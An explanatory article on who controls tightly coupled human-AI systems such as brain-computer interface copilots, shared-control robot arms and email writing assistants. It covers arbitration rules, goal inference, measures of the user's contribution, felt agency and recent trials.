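# Whether the human or the AI controls a tightly coupled human-AI system

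## What it means to control a joint human-AI system

A tightly coupled human-AI system is a person and an AI linked so closely that their contributions combine into a single action or message. The link may be a brain implant, a wearable device, or an assistant program that is present whenever the person writes or plans. An observer sees only the result, which rarely shows whether the person or the AI determined it, or how much the company that built and maintains the system determined it in advance. Engineers of assistive robots, psychologists who study the experience of acting, and philosophers of responsibility have all studied who controls such a system, but they don't all mean the same thing by "control".

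A woman wants to turn down a colleague's invitation by email. She types "Thank you for thinking of me", and a language model in her email program suggests the next sentence in grey, "Could I let you know next week?" The suggestion is polite and saves her an awkward minute, so she accepts it with a keypress and sends the message. The colleague now believes that she is undecided, and she may have become so.

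In a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a man paralysed from the waist down used a cap of electrodes to steer a robotic arm. He tried to move each of four coloured blocks on a table to whichever of four crosses the researchers named. He controlled only the steering. A camera and an image-recognition program located the blocks and crosses, and whenever the gripper came within 2.54 cm of a block or cross, the arm picked up or set down a block by itself. *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), an announcement from UCLA's Samueli engineering school, reports that he moved the four blocks in about six and a half minutes and could not do the arm task at all without the AI. The supplement to the published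 paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), reports on an easier version with one block per trial, in which he succeeded in ten of 32 trials with the AI and in none of 32 when he had to trigger each grasp himself by holding the arm in place.

### How the link works

The man's cap was part of a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that turns brain activity into commands or words. Electrodes record the activity, and a program called a decoder estimates what the user intends. A cursor, robot or speech synthesiser acts on that estimate while the user watches and makes corrections. In the Los Angeles system, the man attempted to move his left leg for "left", his right leg for "right" and both legs for "up", and stayed still for "down". A neural network detected the corresponding patterns, and a second, statistical stage turned them into a velocity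 and adjusted as his signals drifted.

So even without an assistant, a program has to guess which movement the user intends. Signals recorded through the scalp are noisy, so the researchers added a second program, the copilot, which uses information from outside the brain: camera images, earlier movements and the structure of the task. Lee and colleagues give the example of a user who manages only the command "move forward" while a cup stands on the table. Since people mostly pick up cups to drink, a copilot could infer that the user wants a drink and help bring the cup to the mouth. Engineers call it shared control when the user's command and the machine's plan jointly determine the action.

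Implanted electrodes record a cleaner signal than wearables such as electrode caps and consumer headsets, but they require brain surgery. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes an implant that decoded the intended finger movements of a man with paralysis, who used them to fly a quadcopter in a game. Other implants send current into the brain, as deep brain stimulators do for movement disorders. A constant AI assistant, like the woman's email program, records nothing from the brain, but the coupling is tight because the assistant is always there and its words go out as hers. She could also give the machine far more information than the paralysed man could, because she could type anything, although she pressed only one key.

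### Four tests of control

"Who is in control?" runs together four questions, which can have different answers for the same action.

Origination concerns who produced the option. The language model produced it in the email, while the researchers produced it in the robot trial by telling the man which block to put where. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether an AI would displace his own goals.

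Difference-making concerns whether changing a party's input would change the outcome. The woman made a difference if another message would have gone out had she been more set on refusing. The model made a difference if she would have accepted another sentence had the model ranked it first. Both may be true, because difference-making comes in degrees and two parties can have it at once. Testing for it requires varying an input, or finding cases in which it varied, and comparing the outcomes, because the finished message alone doesn't show it. In the robot trial, the man's signals made the difference to where the arm went, and the copilot made the difference to whether he could move any block successfully.

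A veto is the power to prevent an outcome. To use it, a person needs enough time and information, as well as a way to stop the system. The man could steer away before the gripper came within range of a block. Once the arm had picked up the wrong block, he could carry it back, but that corrected the mistake after it had happened.

Rule-setting means deciding the system's defaults, its updates and who has access. The Los Angeles researchers chose the 2.54 cm radius, the area of table the arm could reach and a five-second pause between grasps. In four of the man's seven runs of the four-block task, they also applied a scoring rule that used each block's position and the direction of his decoded movement to infer which block he meant. Under that rule, the arm once picked up a wrong block and twice failed to set one down on a cross it had reached, and his brain signals alone would not explain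 these three errors.

In the email case, the tests give different results. The model originated the sentence and the woman could veto it, but the company had decided that suggestions would appear unasked and that one keystroke would accept them. Whether her wishes made any difference depends on what she would have done if the model had suggested something else, and she may not know that.

In a laboratory study by Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards objects. A setting between 0 and 1 determined how much the machine contributed to the arm's direction. The arm moved only while the participant pushed the joystick, and the push controlled its speed. At a setting of 1, participants could stop the arm at any moment but could not influence where it went.

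In the second half of that study, participants adjusted the setting themselves with a dial that started each trial at 0.5. The average setting stayed at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials, and in two thirds of them the setting did not change after the trial began. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have biased participants, and suspect that the dial was too much trouble to use during a task. Some participants may also have preferred an even split. Without a second group whose dial started at a different value, we can't distinguish the effect of the default from a real preference.

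### Directing and ratifying

A person directs the AI by supplying the goal that it carries out, and ratifies by approving, or failing to stop, a goal that the AI supplied. The distinction does not depend on who does more of the work. A taxi passenger directs the trip by naming an address, even though the driver does all the driving. An official who signs forty letters prepared by someone else may not have directed any of them.

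Designers of assistive systems generally want the user to direct the system. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) describe the human as the team leader, who sets the high-level objectives, makes decisions at critical points and can override the machine. The machine handles the continuous low-level commands. Under this arrangement the user gives up most of the execution, which is reasonable for someone who cannot move a hand.

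The example of the cup on the table shows that directing and ratifying can be hard to tell apart. The user signaled "forward", and the copilot supplied the goal, "drink". If the user did want a drink, the copilot inferred the goal correctly and the user directed the action. If the user wanted to push the cup aside but drank because the cup had arrived, the user ratified the copilot's choice. The two cases look alike from outside, and the weaker the user's signal, the more often a system will have to guess the goal. Ratifying can also gradually become directing. Someone who rejects nine drafts and keeps the tenth has shaped the result a good deal, even though the machine wrote every word.

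### Agency and the sense of agency

Agency means bringing an action about, and the sense of agency is the feeling of having done so. Either can occur without the other, so asking the user is not a reliable way to settle such cases. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, gives the example of pedestrian crossing buttons in New York, most of which do nothing because timers run the lights. People press them and rarely notice that they have no effect.

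BCI users are especially prone to this error because no limb moves and most of their evidence comes from the screen. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, trained 15 volunteers to move a cursor by imagining that they clasped their left or right hand. In some trials the cursor followed a random path unrelated to their brain activity. By the test of difference-making, the volunteers controlled nothing in those trials, yet they reported control in about 39% of them, mostly when the cursor happened to move in the direction they had been told to move it, though individuals differed widely. The interviews in *What is it like to use a BCI?* fit this pattern, since users' feeling of being the agent was associated with getting the output they intended and with regarding the device as a tool that could not have done the task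 without them.

Feelings of lost control may be accurate, however. All seven users of a consumer headset in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* reported only partial or low control, and one was unsure whether the computer had sometimes acted instead. In the joystick study, ratings of agency fell as the machine's share rose, even though the arm took a shorter path to the object. The participants were contributing less, so the ratings moved in the right direction. A report of feeling in control is some evidence of control, but checking it requires a separate measure of whose input determined the outcome.

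### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have approached control through the question of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* for the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments were demanding "meaningful human control" without having worked out what it meant. They argue that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee this control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the causal chain but has neither the information nor the options to steer it. Another operator may have real options but misjudge what the machine can do.

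They set out two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. They borrow this form from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. One of their examples is an image classifier that successfully separated wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting the snow behind the wolves. An email assistant could fail in the same way. If it produces what most people would write, it will suit the woman whenever she wants what most people want, but this good record won't show that it responds to her reasons.

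The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person accountable for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. The email case fails in the same way if the engineers consider every message the sender's responsibility and the sender has no idea why that sentence appeared.

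The account explicitly leaves open whose reasons the system must track, requiring only that they be human, so a designer's or legislator's reasons can suffice. This is sensible for a self-driving car, which should follow traffic law whatever its passenger thinks of it, but it leaves a gap for tightly coupled systems. A robotic arm, or a system that helps someone write a private letter, could satisfy both conditions and still not be under the control of the person using it. The four tests distinguish between that person, the AI and the company.

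The difference matters in practice because some people propose linking humans more closely to AI so that humans keep their influence. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, which warns against the idea, examines a military version in which BCIs might speed up pilots' cognition if AI-assisted combat becomes too fast for human thought. This might preserve meaningful human control without removing the pilot or slowing the machine. Suppose such a link let a pilot approve targets as fast as an AI selected them. If he would have approved whichever targets it selected, he is ratifying its choices, and the link has not preserved his influence.

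## How shared controllers weigh the user's command against the machine's plan

A shared controller continuously receives two commands, one from the user and one from the machine's planning program, and needs a rule for combining them into one movement, which engineers call arbitration. They usually write the rule as a formula, so anyone with the formula and a record of both commands can calculate how the user's command affected the movement. Nobody can make this calculation for the email assistant, because its user weighs the suggestion in her head.

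In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues trace the term "shared control" to work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. They also sorted 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 by technique, counting some under more than one. Thirty-two blended the user's command with the machine's, 22 inferred the user's intent or goal, and 20 used reinforcement learning, whose use grew sharply in the last year of the period.

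### The weighted average

The simplest arbitration rule is a weighted average. Collier and colleagues, who let people set the machine's share with a dial, write it as

a_output = α·a_robot + (1 − α)·a_user

Here a_user is the velocity the user commands, a_robot is the velocity the planning program would choose, and the arbitration weight α is the machine's share, from 0 to 1. Suppose the user pushes right, (1, 0), the robot plans to go up, (0, 1), and α is 0.6. The output is (0.4, 0.6), which points about 56 degrees away from the user's command. Collier and colleagues call this the disagreement angle, and suggest that a robot could monitor it as a rough sign of whether the user still feels in control. The output is also shorter than either command, so the arm would slow down. Their own robot avoided this slowdown because the joystick alone set its speed.

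How much of the user's command the arm carries out depends on whether it agrees with the machine's plan, as well as on α. An α of 0.6 gives the user's command a weight of 40%, but if the user pushes right and the machine plans to go left, the arm moves left at a fifth of full speed. If both commands are to go right, the arm goes right at every value of α. Averaging can also produce a movement that neither the user nor the machine would have chosen. If a wheelchair is heading for a pillar and the user steers right while the machine steers equally far left, an even blend sends it straight into the pillar, though either command alone was safe.

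A steady pull from the machine also limits how far the user can move the arm from the machine's goal. For example, a planning program might command 1 cm per second for every centimetre between the arm and the goal it has picked, while the joystick commands at most 10 cm per second. With α at 0.6, the two weighted commands cancel when 0.6 times the distance equals 0.4 times 10, so the arm stops 6.7 cm from the machine's goal. With α at 0.9, it stops 1.1 cm away. A user who wants a cup 20 cm from that goal can't reach it at either setting, however hard they push, unless the push leads the controller to pick another goal or lower α.

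Some systems divide the task instead of blending commands. Farhadi and colleagues describe arrangements in which the human positions the robot's hand while the robot controls its orientation or grip. The Los Angeles arm worked much like this. The man steered the arm and the program handled the grasping, so no single value of α describes how they shared the work.

### Confidence-based arbitration

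A fixed weight gives the machine the same share of control whether or not it has identified the user's goal correctly. Dragan and Srinivasa argue in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) that the machine's weight, α, should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user. α stays low while the controller has little evidence about what the user wants, and it rises as evidence for one goal builds up.

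*Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) compares two such rules. Eight students moved their own arms to guide a robot arm to one of two objects on a table. Under the timid rule, α rose with confidence but levelled off before the machine took over completely. Under the aggressive rule, the machine took full control once confidence passed a threshold. The aggressive rule was faster on hard tasks when the robot predicted the right object, and slower whenever it predicted the wrong one. The researchers calculated that it would save time overall only if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That figure is a poor guide to the break-even error rate for, say, a brain implant, because it comes from eight people, one robot and errors the researchers had designed to be correctable.

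*Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation* (2024) applies the principle to brain-controlled machines. Its controller estimates where the user wants a robot to go and computes α from its confidence in that estimate. Collier and colleagues point out that such rules ignore the user's own preference about α. Users also may not notice when α changes. In Collier and colleagues' study, when two trials differed in α by 0.1, most participants judged the machine's help to be equal. At a difference of 0.2, more participants judged correctly than not.

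### Inferring the goal

A controller can express its confidence as a probability and compute it with Bayes' rule. For example, two cups stand on a table, and the user has taken cup A on four mornings out of five. The controller therefore starts with a probability, called a prior, of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The user then makes a movement that is three times as likely from someone who wants B as from someone who wants A. Multiplying each prior by the movement's relative likelihood gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for B, or 57% and 43% once they are scaled to add up to 100%. A still leads, even though the movement favoured B. After a second, independent movement of the same kind, the values are 0.8 and 1.8, and B leads with 69%.

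The three-to-one ratio has to come from a model of how people move. *Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) assumes that users try to keep the cost of their path low, such as the sum of squared speeds along it. For each goal, the controller adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the best way to finish, then subtracts the cost of the best path from the start. The likelihood of the user's movement given that goal falls exponentially with this excess. If a movement lies on the best path to B but has an excess of 1.1 for A, the ratio is e to the power 1.1, or about three to one in favor of B. However, Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that some users go straight for the object while others move in one dimension at a time. Users who move in one dimension at a time will produce misleading ratios until the controller has learned their habits.

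The two movements must also be independent. If a controller reads the joystick 20 times a second and multiplies by the same ratio each time, it will count one brief twitch as many separate requests.

Whoever sets the prior decides how much effort a user needs to get an unusual wish across. With equal priors, the first movement alone would have put the probability of B at 75%. *Towards Probabilistic Inference of Human Motor Intentions by Assistive Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a brain-controlled robot with equal priors, which its designers chose because they think prior information can wrongly favour one interpretation. Their controller therefore ignores any information in the user's habits and relies entirely on a noisy signal.

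Leaving a goal off the controller's list can do more damage than a poor prior. Suppose a user wants to push both cups aside to reach a book. If the list contains only cups A and B, their probabilities still add up to one, and the controller may become confident that the user wants whichever cup is nearer the book. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues propose a robot that checks whether any goal on its list explains the user's input. If none does, the robot hands back control, records how the user does the task and adds the new goal to its list.

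A controller can help without settling on one goal by choosing the movement with the lowest expected cost, weighting each goal by its probability. If A is 45 degrees to the left and B 45 degrees to the right, with probabilities of 57% and 43%, the movement that reduces the expected distance fastest points almost straight ahead, about 8 degrees towards A. This helps the user in either case and leaves the choice open. Ideally the calculation would also include the information that the user's next commands might give about the goal, but this is usually too slow to compute. A common shortcut, hindsight optimisation, assumes that the goal will be certain after the controller's next move, so a controller that uses it never pauses to ask the user or moves in order to find out.

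### Counting the machine's motion as the user's wish

All of these calculations go wrong if the controller treats motion it caused as evidence of what the user wants. After the first movement towards B, cup A still led with 57%, so the controller steers the arm towards A. If it now updates on the arm's motion instead of the joystick, and counts motion towards A as three to one in favour of A, the weights become 2.4 and 0.6. This returns A to its starting 80% and cancels the effect of the user's signal. Another such step takes A to 92%. Under confidence-based arbitration, α then rises, the arm moves further towards A, and the controller counts that motion as more evidence for A.

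A robot that updates its prediction only on the user's own commands can still reinforce its own errors, because the user may follow the robot's motion. In the experiment by Dragan and colleagues, a tracking system followed the user's body, which the robot could not move. Even so, some participants followed the robot's motion under the aggressive rule without realising that they weren't in control. This did no harm because the robot's prediction matched what they intended. Had the prediction been wrong, the movements of a user who followed the robot in the same way would have seemed to confirm it.

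User resistance also causes problems for controllers that learn a user's habits from commands. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that when aggressive assistance moves the robot toward the wrong goal, the user's commands become reactions to the robot. The controller then learns how the user resists the robot's mistakes.

### Copilots trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. A copilot trained this way may use a neural network to compute a movement from the user's command and the positions of nearby objects. The network may contain no α to inspect. Training takes far more attempts than a patient could make, so engineers often use a simulated user that sends noisy commands towards a known target.

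The reward determines how much weight the copilot gives the user's command. If the reward depends only on reaching the target, and the layout of the scene usually reveals the target, the copilot can earn nearly the full reward while ignoring the command. To give the command more weight, designers can subtract reward when the copilot departs from it. They can also have the copilot score all possible movements and, among those that score nearly as well as the best, execute the one closest to the command.

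*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes a controller that learns, through reinforcement learning, how to divide control between the human and the robot. It gives the human more authority at decision points, such as where two paths lead around an obstacle or where the arm could go to either of two objects. It detects a decision point when the directions recommended by its planning programs form two clusters instead of one. The machine can do most of the steering between decision points, so its average share of control over the whole trip may be large even though the human chose the destination.

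### Noise or a change of mind

Brain signals fluctuate even when the user's intention doesn't, so many controllers smooth them. A simple smoother might compute the direction as 80% of its previous estimate plus 20% of the newest command, with right as +1 and left as −1. If a user who has been steering right produces one stray "left", the estimate drops from 1 to 0.6 and the arm correctly keeps going right. If the user has decided to go left and keeps commanding it, the estimate runs 0.6, 0.28, 0.02, −0.18, and the arm keeps going right for three steps. After the first "left", the controller has received the same commands in both cases, so it has to respond the same way.

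Saussus, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilization-Responsiveness Trade-offs in Continuous Shared-Control for Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, measured this trade-off in macaques performing navigation tasks through a BCI. Their controller combined the decoded command with a temporal prior, an expectation based on what came before, and weighted the two by confidence. In tasks with obstacles, it nearly eliminated failures while preserving the directional structure of the monkeys' commands. When goals changed abruptly, the prior briefly made the controller sluggish. Resetting the prior returned performance to baseline.

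However, something has to trigger the reset. An experimenter who moves the target knows when the goal has changed. At home, the controller would have to detect a change of mind in the same noisy signals, or the user would need a second, more reliable signal for "start again". A delay in detecting the change matters most for the veto, because a wheelchair that stops three steps late may already be on the stairs.

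The designers of the robot with equal priors rejected temporal smoothing for a related reason. They warn of "velocity collapse", in which accumulated earlier commitments prevent the system from controlling its speed in real time. Their robot uses only the evidence from the current interval and changes its speed less when that evidence is weak, so a doubtful reading causes only a small error, which the user can correct.

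### Measuring the user's contribution

The common tests of shared controllers do not measure whose input determined the result. Hagenow and colleagues list these tests as a workload questionnaire, tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time. A machine that got the target from the experimenter and ignored the user could do well on all of them. Dragan and colleagues did give their robot the user's goal in the trials where it was meant to have the right object. That was a sensible way to study the effects of errors, but success in those trials is not evidence that the robot responded to the user's choice.

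Information theory can measure the user's contribution in bits, regardless of who makes the movement. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A user who chooses freely among eight targets can supply up to 3 bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, even if the machine then makes nearly all of the movement. Choosing from a two-item menu supplies at most 1 bit, even if the user guides the arm the whole way. A taxi passenger who names one of a million addresses supplies about 20 bits without driving.

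Errors reduce the amount of information that gets through. If the system reaches the intended target out of eight in 80% of trials and otherwise ends up at any of the other seven with equal probability, about 1.7 of the 3 bits get through. Predictable habits also reduce the amount. Someone who takes cup A four mornings out of five supplies only 0.72 bits per choice, even though they are free to take cup B every morning. The measure also doesn't reflect who came up with the options, so a choice among eight targets carries the same 3 bits whether the user or the manufacturer drew up the list.

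A more serious weakness is that the outcome can match the user's wish without depending on the user's command. If a person wants coffee every morning and water every night, a machine that chooses by the clock will match those wishes perfectly over a month, at 1 bit per choice, even with the electrodes unplugged.

The only way to tell the two apart is to change the user's input. In an input-swap test, the experimenter replaces the user's command with one that expresses a different wish, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the outcome changes. The two-cup controller shows why this test is necessary. If it commits after one movement, it assigns cup A a probability of 57% when the movement is towards B and 92% when it is towards A, so the arm fetches A in both cases. A user who wants A four times out of five therefore gets the right cup 80% of the time, even though their movement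 never affects which cup arrives. If the controller waits for two movements, swapping both changes the outcome, because two movements towards B give B a probability of 69%, while two towards A give A 97%.

The test's result depends on which feature of the input the experimenter changes. In Collier and colleagues' study, with α at 1, not pushing the joystick would have stopped the arm, but pushing it right instead of left would have changed nothing. Replacing the command with random noise would test only whether the controller needs a meaningful signal.

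Engineers can run the test on recordings by feeding a command stored from one trial into the controller in another. This works well over short stretches, but over longer ones the arm takes a different path, and the stored commands no longer match what a person watching that path would have done. A live test avoids this problem but requires deliberately overriding a disabled person's command, so it needs consent and a harmless task.

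### Empowerment as a goal for the machine

Some researchers have proposed building the user's influence into the machine's objective. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can change future states. It is the largest number of bits the person could transmit, through their choice of actions, to the state of the world a given number of steps later. When chance plays no part, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person could bring about. A wheelchair user who can reach any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. If the doors to two of the rooms close, the user has 1 bit.

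An assistant that maximised this quantity would open doors and clear obstacles without guessing which room the user wants, so it would avoid errors from wrong priors and incomplete lists of goals. It would also have a reason not to override the user, because commands that change nothing transmit no information.

The objective ignores how much each option is worth. It counts a broom cupboard as much as a bathroom, and it counts the bottom of a staircase as another place the user could end up. It also doesn't reward finishing a task. Once the user has decided to go to the bathroom, the best help is to take them there. But they can reach fewer places in the next few steps from the bathroom than from the hallway, so an assistant with no other objective would have a reason to keep them in the hallway. Designers can reduce this problem by making the assistant look further ahead or by changing which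 states count as distinct, and each of these decisions is a form of rule-setting.

Empowerment also measures what a person could do, whether or not they do it. If all four doors are open, the user has 2 bits of empowerment, even if the wheelchair suggests every destination and the user always accepts.

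## Trials of brain- and joystick-controlled robots with AI help

The arbitration formula gives the weight of the user's command, but not what people can achieve with that weight when their signals are noisy. Three recent trials, two using brain signals and one using a joystick, compared more AI help with less. All three measured how well people did the task, and in two of them participants also reported how much they felt in control.

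### A cursor and an arm steered by brain signals

Lee and colleagues tested their copilots on the paralysed man with the electrode cap and on three healthy people. The healthy participants gave commands by moving their hands and feet, and the man by attempting to move his legs. In the first task, they steered a cursor from the middle of a screen to a target at one of eight positions around it and had to hold it there for half a second. According to a review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot raised the man's rate of hitting targets by a factor of 3.9 and the healthy participants' rate by a factor of 2.1. The hit rate measures the man and the copilot together, so it doesn't show that his own control improved, although Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* describes the result as the man controlling the cursor 3.9 times better.

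Most of the gain came at the end of the movement. Participants did not first touch the target significantly sooner, but the median time they then needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds. The copilot estimated which of the possible targets the user wanted and pulled the cursor towards it, more strongly as the cursor came closer. This pull would hinder a user who wanted to stop just beside a target, but the task never required that.

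The participants' signals still determined which target the cursor reached. The copilot received only the cursor's position and the decoded velocity, not the correct target, and the researchers cleared its memory before every trial. Since the median success rate with the copilot was 100%, the information about the target must have come from the participants. It probably didn't come from their eyes, which tend to turn to a new target regardless of what the person wants. When the researchers tried to read the target's position from the decoder's internal state, they were right 8% of the time, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

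The healthy participants also improved in the single-block arm task, where the man went from 0 to 10 successes in 32 trials. According to the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, one went from 10 to 25 successes in 32 trials, another from 3 to 8 in 16, and the third from 12 to 30 in 32.

Without the copilot, participants had to keep the arm within 6 cm of one spot for four seconds, and the gripper then came down there whether or not it was above a block. With the copilot, the arm aimed for the object's exact position and grasped or released a block by itself under the 2.54 cm rule. The AI took over keeping the arm still and the final aiming, but the user still had to steer to the right block. An arm that picked a block and a cross at random would succeed in one trial in 16, or two in 32, so ten successes are good evidence that the man's signals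 guided the arm.

Under this rule, however, the arm picked up any available block within range, even if the user was only moving the arm over it on the way to another. In the single-block task, the blocks were at least 12 cm apart, which left about 7 cm between their pick-up zones. In the four-block task, the researchers dropped the blocks at random and moved only those that were out of the arm's reach or within about 5 cm of another block or a cross, so two pick-up zones could touch.

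The supplement also lists the three errors under the early scoring rule. The time difference was 5.3 seconds for the wrong block, and 18.4 and 10.7 seconds for the two failures to set a block down. The researchers kept all three errors in their statistics because the errors lowered the measured performance. Someone watching the arm take the wrong block would have thought the man had chosen it, and only the log and the published rule show that the rule contributed to the error.

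By the end of his seven four-block runs, the man had put 93% of the blocks on the right crosses, which the review reports as a 93% success rate. That is far above his 31% in the single-block task, mainly because he could carry a misplaced block back and try again, whereas a wrong placement ended a single-block trial. A typical four-block run took him 392 seconds, compared with 136 for the healthy participants. The supplement lists no four-block runs without the copilot, so UCLA Samueli's statement that he could not do the task without AI appears to rest on his 32 failures with single blocks.

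He was also not a typical patient. The researchers tried two other paralysed people for a day each but stopped because the decoder could not distinguish their attempted leg movements well enough. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* quotes the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández, who notes that the study had a single patient and no control group, and that its tasks did not simulate daily life. Fernández also thinks that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". This is true of where the arm went, but less true of when the gripper closed. Lee and colleagues warn that copilots that do more of the work may reduce the user's autonomy.

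### Three levels of autonomy in a simulated kitchen

In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues tested 30 healthy adults in pairs. Each person controlled a wheeled robot in a simulated kitchen, using an electrode cap, an eye tracker and a sensor on the jaw muscle. The researchers assigned each person a dish and a drink, such as pasta and wine. A pair succeeded if both people had the right items in front of them within ten minutes.

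Every pair did the task at three levels of autonomy. In assisted teleoperation, users drove the robot by looking at zones on the screen, selected an object by looking at it for three seconds, and chose between two actions by imagining a left or right movement. In shared autonomy, they looked at a destination and the robot drove there by itself. In full automation, they picked a dish and a drink from pictures by imagining movements, and the robot did everything else.

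| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Pairs that ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Pairs that got a wrong item | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

The third row is calculated by subtraction, because a pair could fail only by running out of time or getting a wrong item. The difference between 12 and 10 successes may be due to chance. But most teleoperation failures came from running out of time, while full automation failed only by serving the wrong item. The user of a fully automated robot gives very few commands, so one misread command can lead the robot to complete the wrong task.

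When the system decoded one of the two options, that option turned blue, and users could cancel it by clenching their jaw, which a sensor detected. The robot then automatically carried out the other option. Users could therefore switch options with a clench, but they had no jaw signal for rejecting both.

The jaw was also a much better source of commands than the brain. The system recognised clenches with 96% accuracy and imagined movements with 59%, where guessing would give 50%. With only two options, a user could wait for one to turn blue and clench if it was wrong, so the brain signal would not affect the result. Something like this probably happened under full automation, where each pair had to make four two-way choices and two thirds of the pairs succeeded. At 59% accuracy, they would get all four right in about one run in eight. The system waited for three matching readings in a row,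 which would raise this to about one in four if the readings were independent.

Participants rated full automation as the least work and the easiest to use. They found shared autonomy easier to use than teleoperation, but not significantly less work. The results for felt agency were weak. The level of autonomy had a barely significant overall effect on how much participants felt in control (p = 0.046) and no significant effect on how helpless they felt. In pairwise comparisons, no difference in felt control was significant, though shared autonomy came closest, with a higher rating than full automation (p = 0.065). The paper's introduction states that participants rated teleoperation significantly worse for agency, but these comparisons don't support that.

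The three levels also differed in ways largely unrelated to how much the user decided. Users selected items with the unreliable brain signal under full automation but with the eye tracker under shared autonomy. After a failed grasp, users had to repeat the command under teleoperation, while the robot retried once by itself under shared autonomy and as often as necessary under full automation. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between shared autonomy and full automation might have changed if both had used the eye tracker.

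### The trade-off between performance and felt agency

Collier and colleagues found a clearer loss of felt agency in their joystick study. In the first half, when the dial was not in use, each of the 24 people rated four statements about the arm, such as whether they felt they were causing the movement they saw. They did this at five values of α, from 0 to 1. All four ratings showed the loss, mostly in the middle of the range of α, with no significant difference between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. Higher ratings went with longer, less direct paths (r = 0.52 across 120 trials).

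The correlation alone doesn't establish that people must choose between a good result and a feeling of control. Raising α straightened the path, because the machine always headed directly for the object, and also reduced the participant's influence on the arm's direction, so the two measures would be correlated even if neither affected the other. In some trials at high α, the path was nearly straight and the participant still rated their agency above neutral, so losing the feeling of control is not inevitable.

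The trade-off may also depend on how good the user's own signal is. One theory of felt agency, the comparator model, holds that people compare the outcome they expected with the one they got, and feel less in control when the two differ. A healthy person with a joystick already gets roughly the movement they expect, so the machine's help mostly moves the arm away from it. For someone whose brain signals often send the arm the wrong way, help may bring the movement closer to what they intended. Collier and colleagues cite several studies in which automation raised felt agency, and in the kitchen trial shared autonomy raised the number of successful pairs from two to twelve without a measurable loss of felt agency. However, people can feel in control of things they don't affect, so a higher rating wouldn't prove that the user was contributing more.

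Earlier trials had suggested that disabled users don't always want the most efficient mode. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), Kim, Knudsen and colleagues tested a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm with people who had spinal cord injuries. According to the University of Central Florida's Assistive Robotics Lab, which ran the study, two small groups used the arm for three weeks, either steering it manually or supervising an autonomous mode. Collier and colleagues report that the autonomous mode took significantly less effort, but mean satisfaction at the end was higher for manual control. The study had only ten participants, so one or two people could have produced the difference in satisfaction.

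In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues studied people with mobility impairments and a robot that feeds its user. In Collier and colleagues' summary, participants tended to prefer modes that took more effort but gave them more control. Those with milder impairments also seemed to expect more of the robot.

Participants' satisfaction and preferences in these trials are a reason not to generalise from the kitchen trial, though they don't show who was in control. The kitchen trial's participants were healthy and generally preferred full automation, but they gave up very little by letting a robot serve simulated pasta. Douglas and colleagues suggest that people with severe impairments would care more about keeping their agency. Their own trial couldn't test this, but the earlier trials are consistent with it.

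### Who sets the weight

In the cursor task, Lee and colleagues multiplied the user's velocity by 0.6 and the copilot's by 0.3 before adding them, and participants could not change either number. In the kitchen task, every participant used all three levels in a random order. Only the joystick study let users set the machine's share, and their average setting was often close to the dial's starting value of 0.5.

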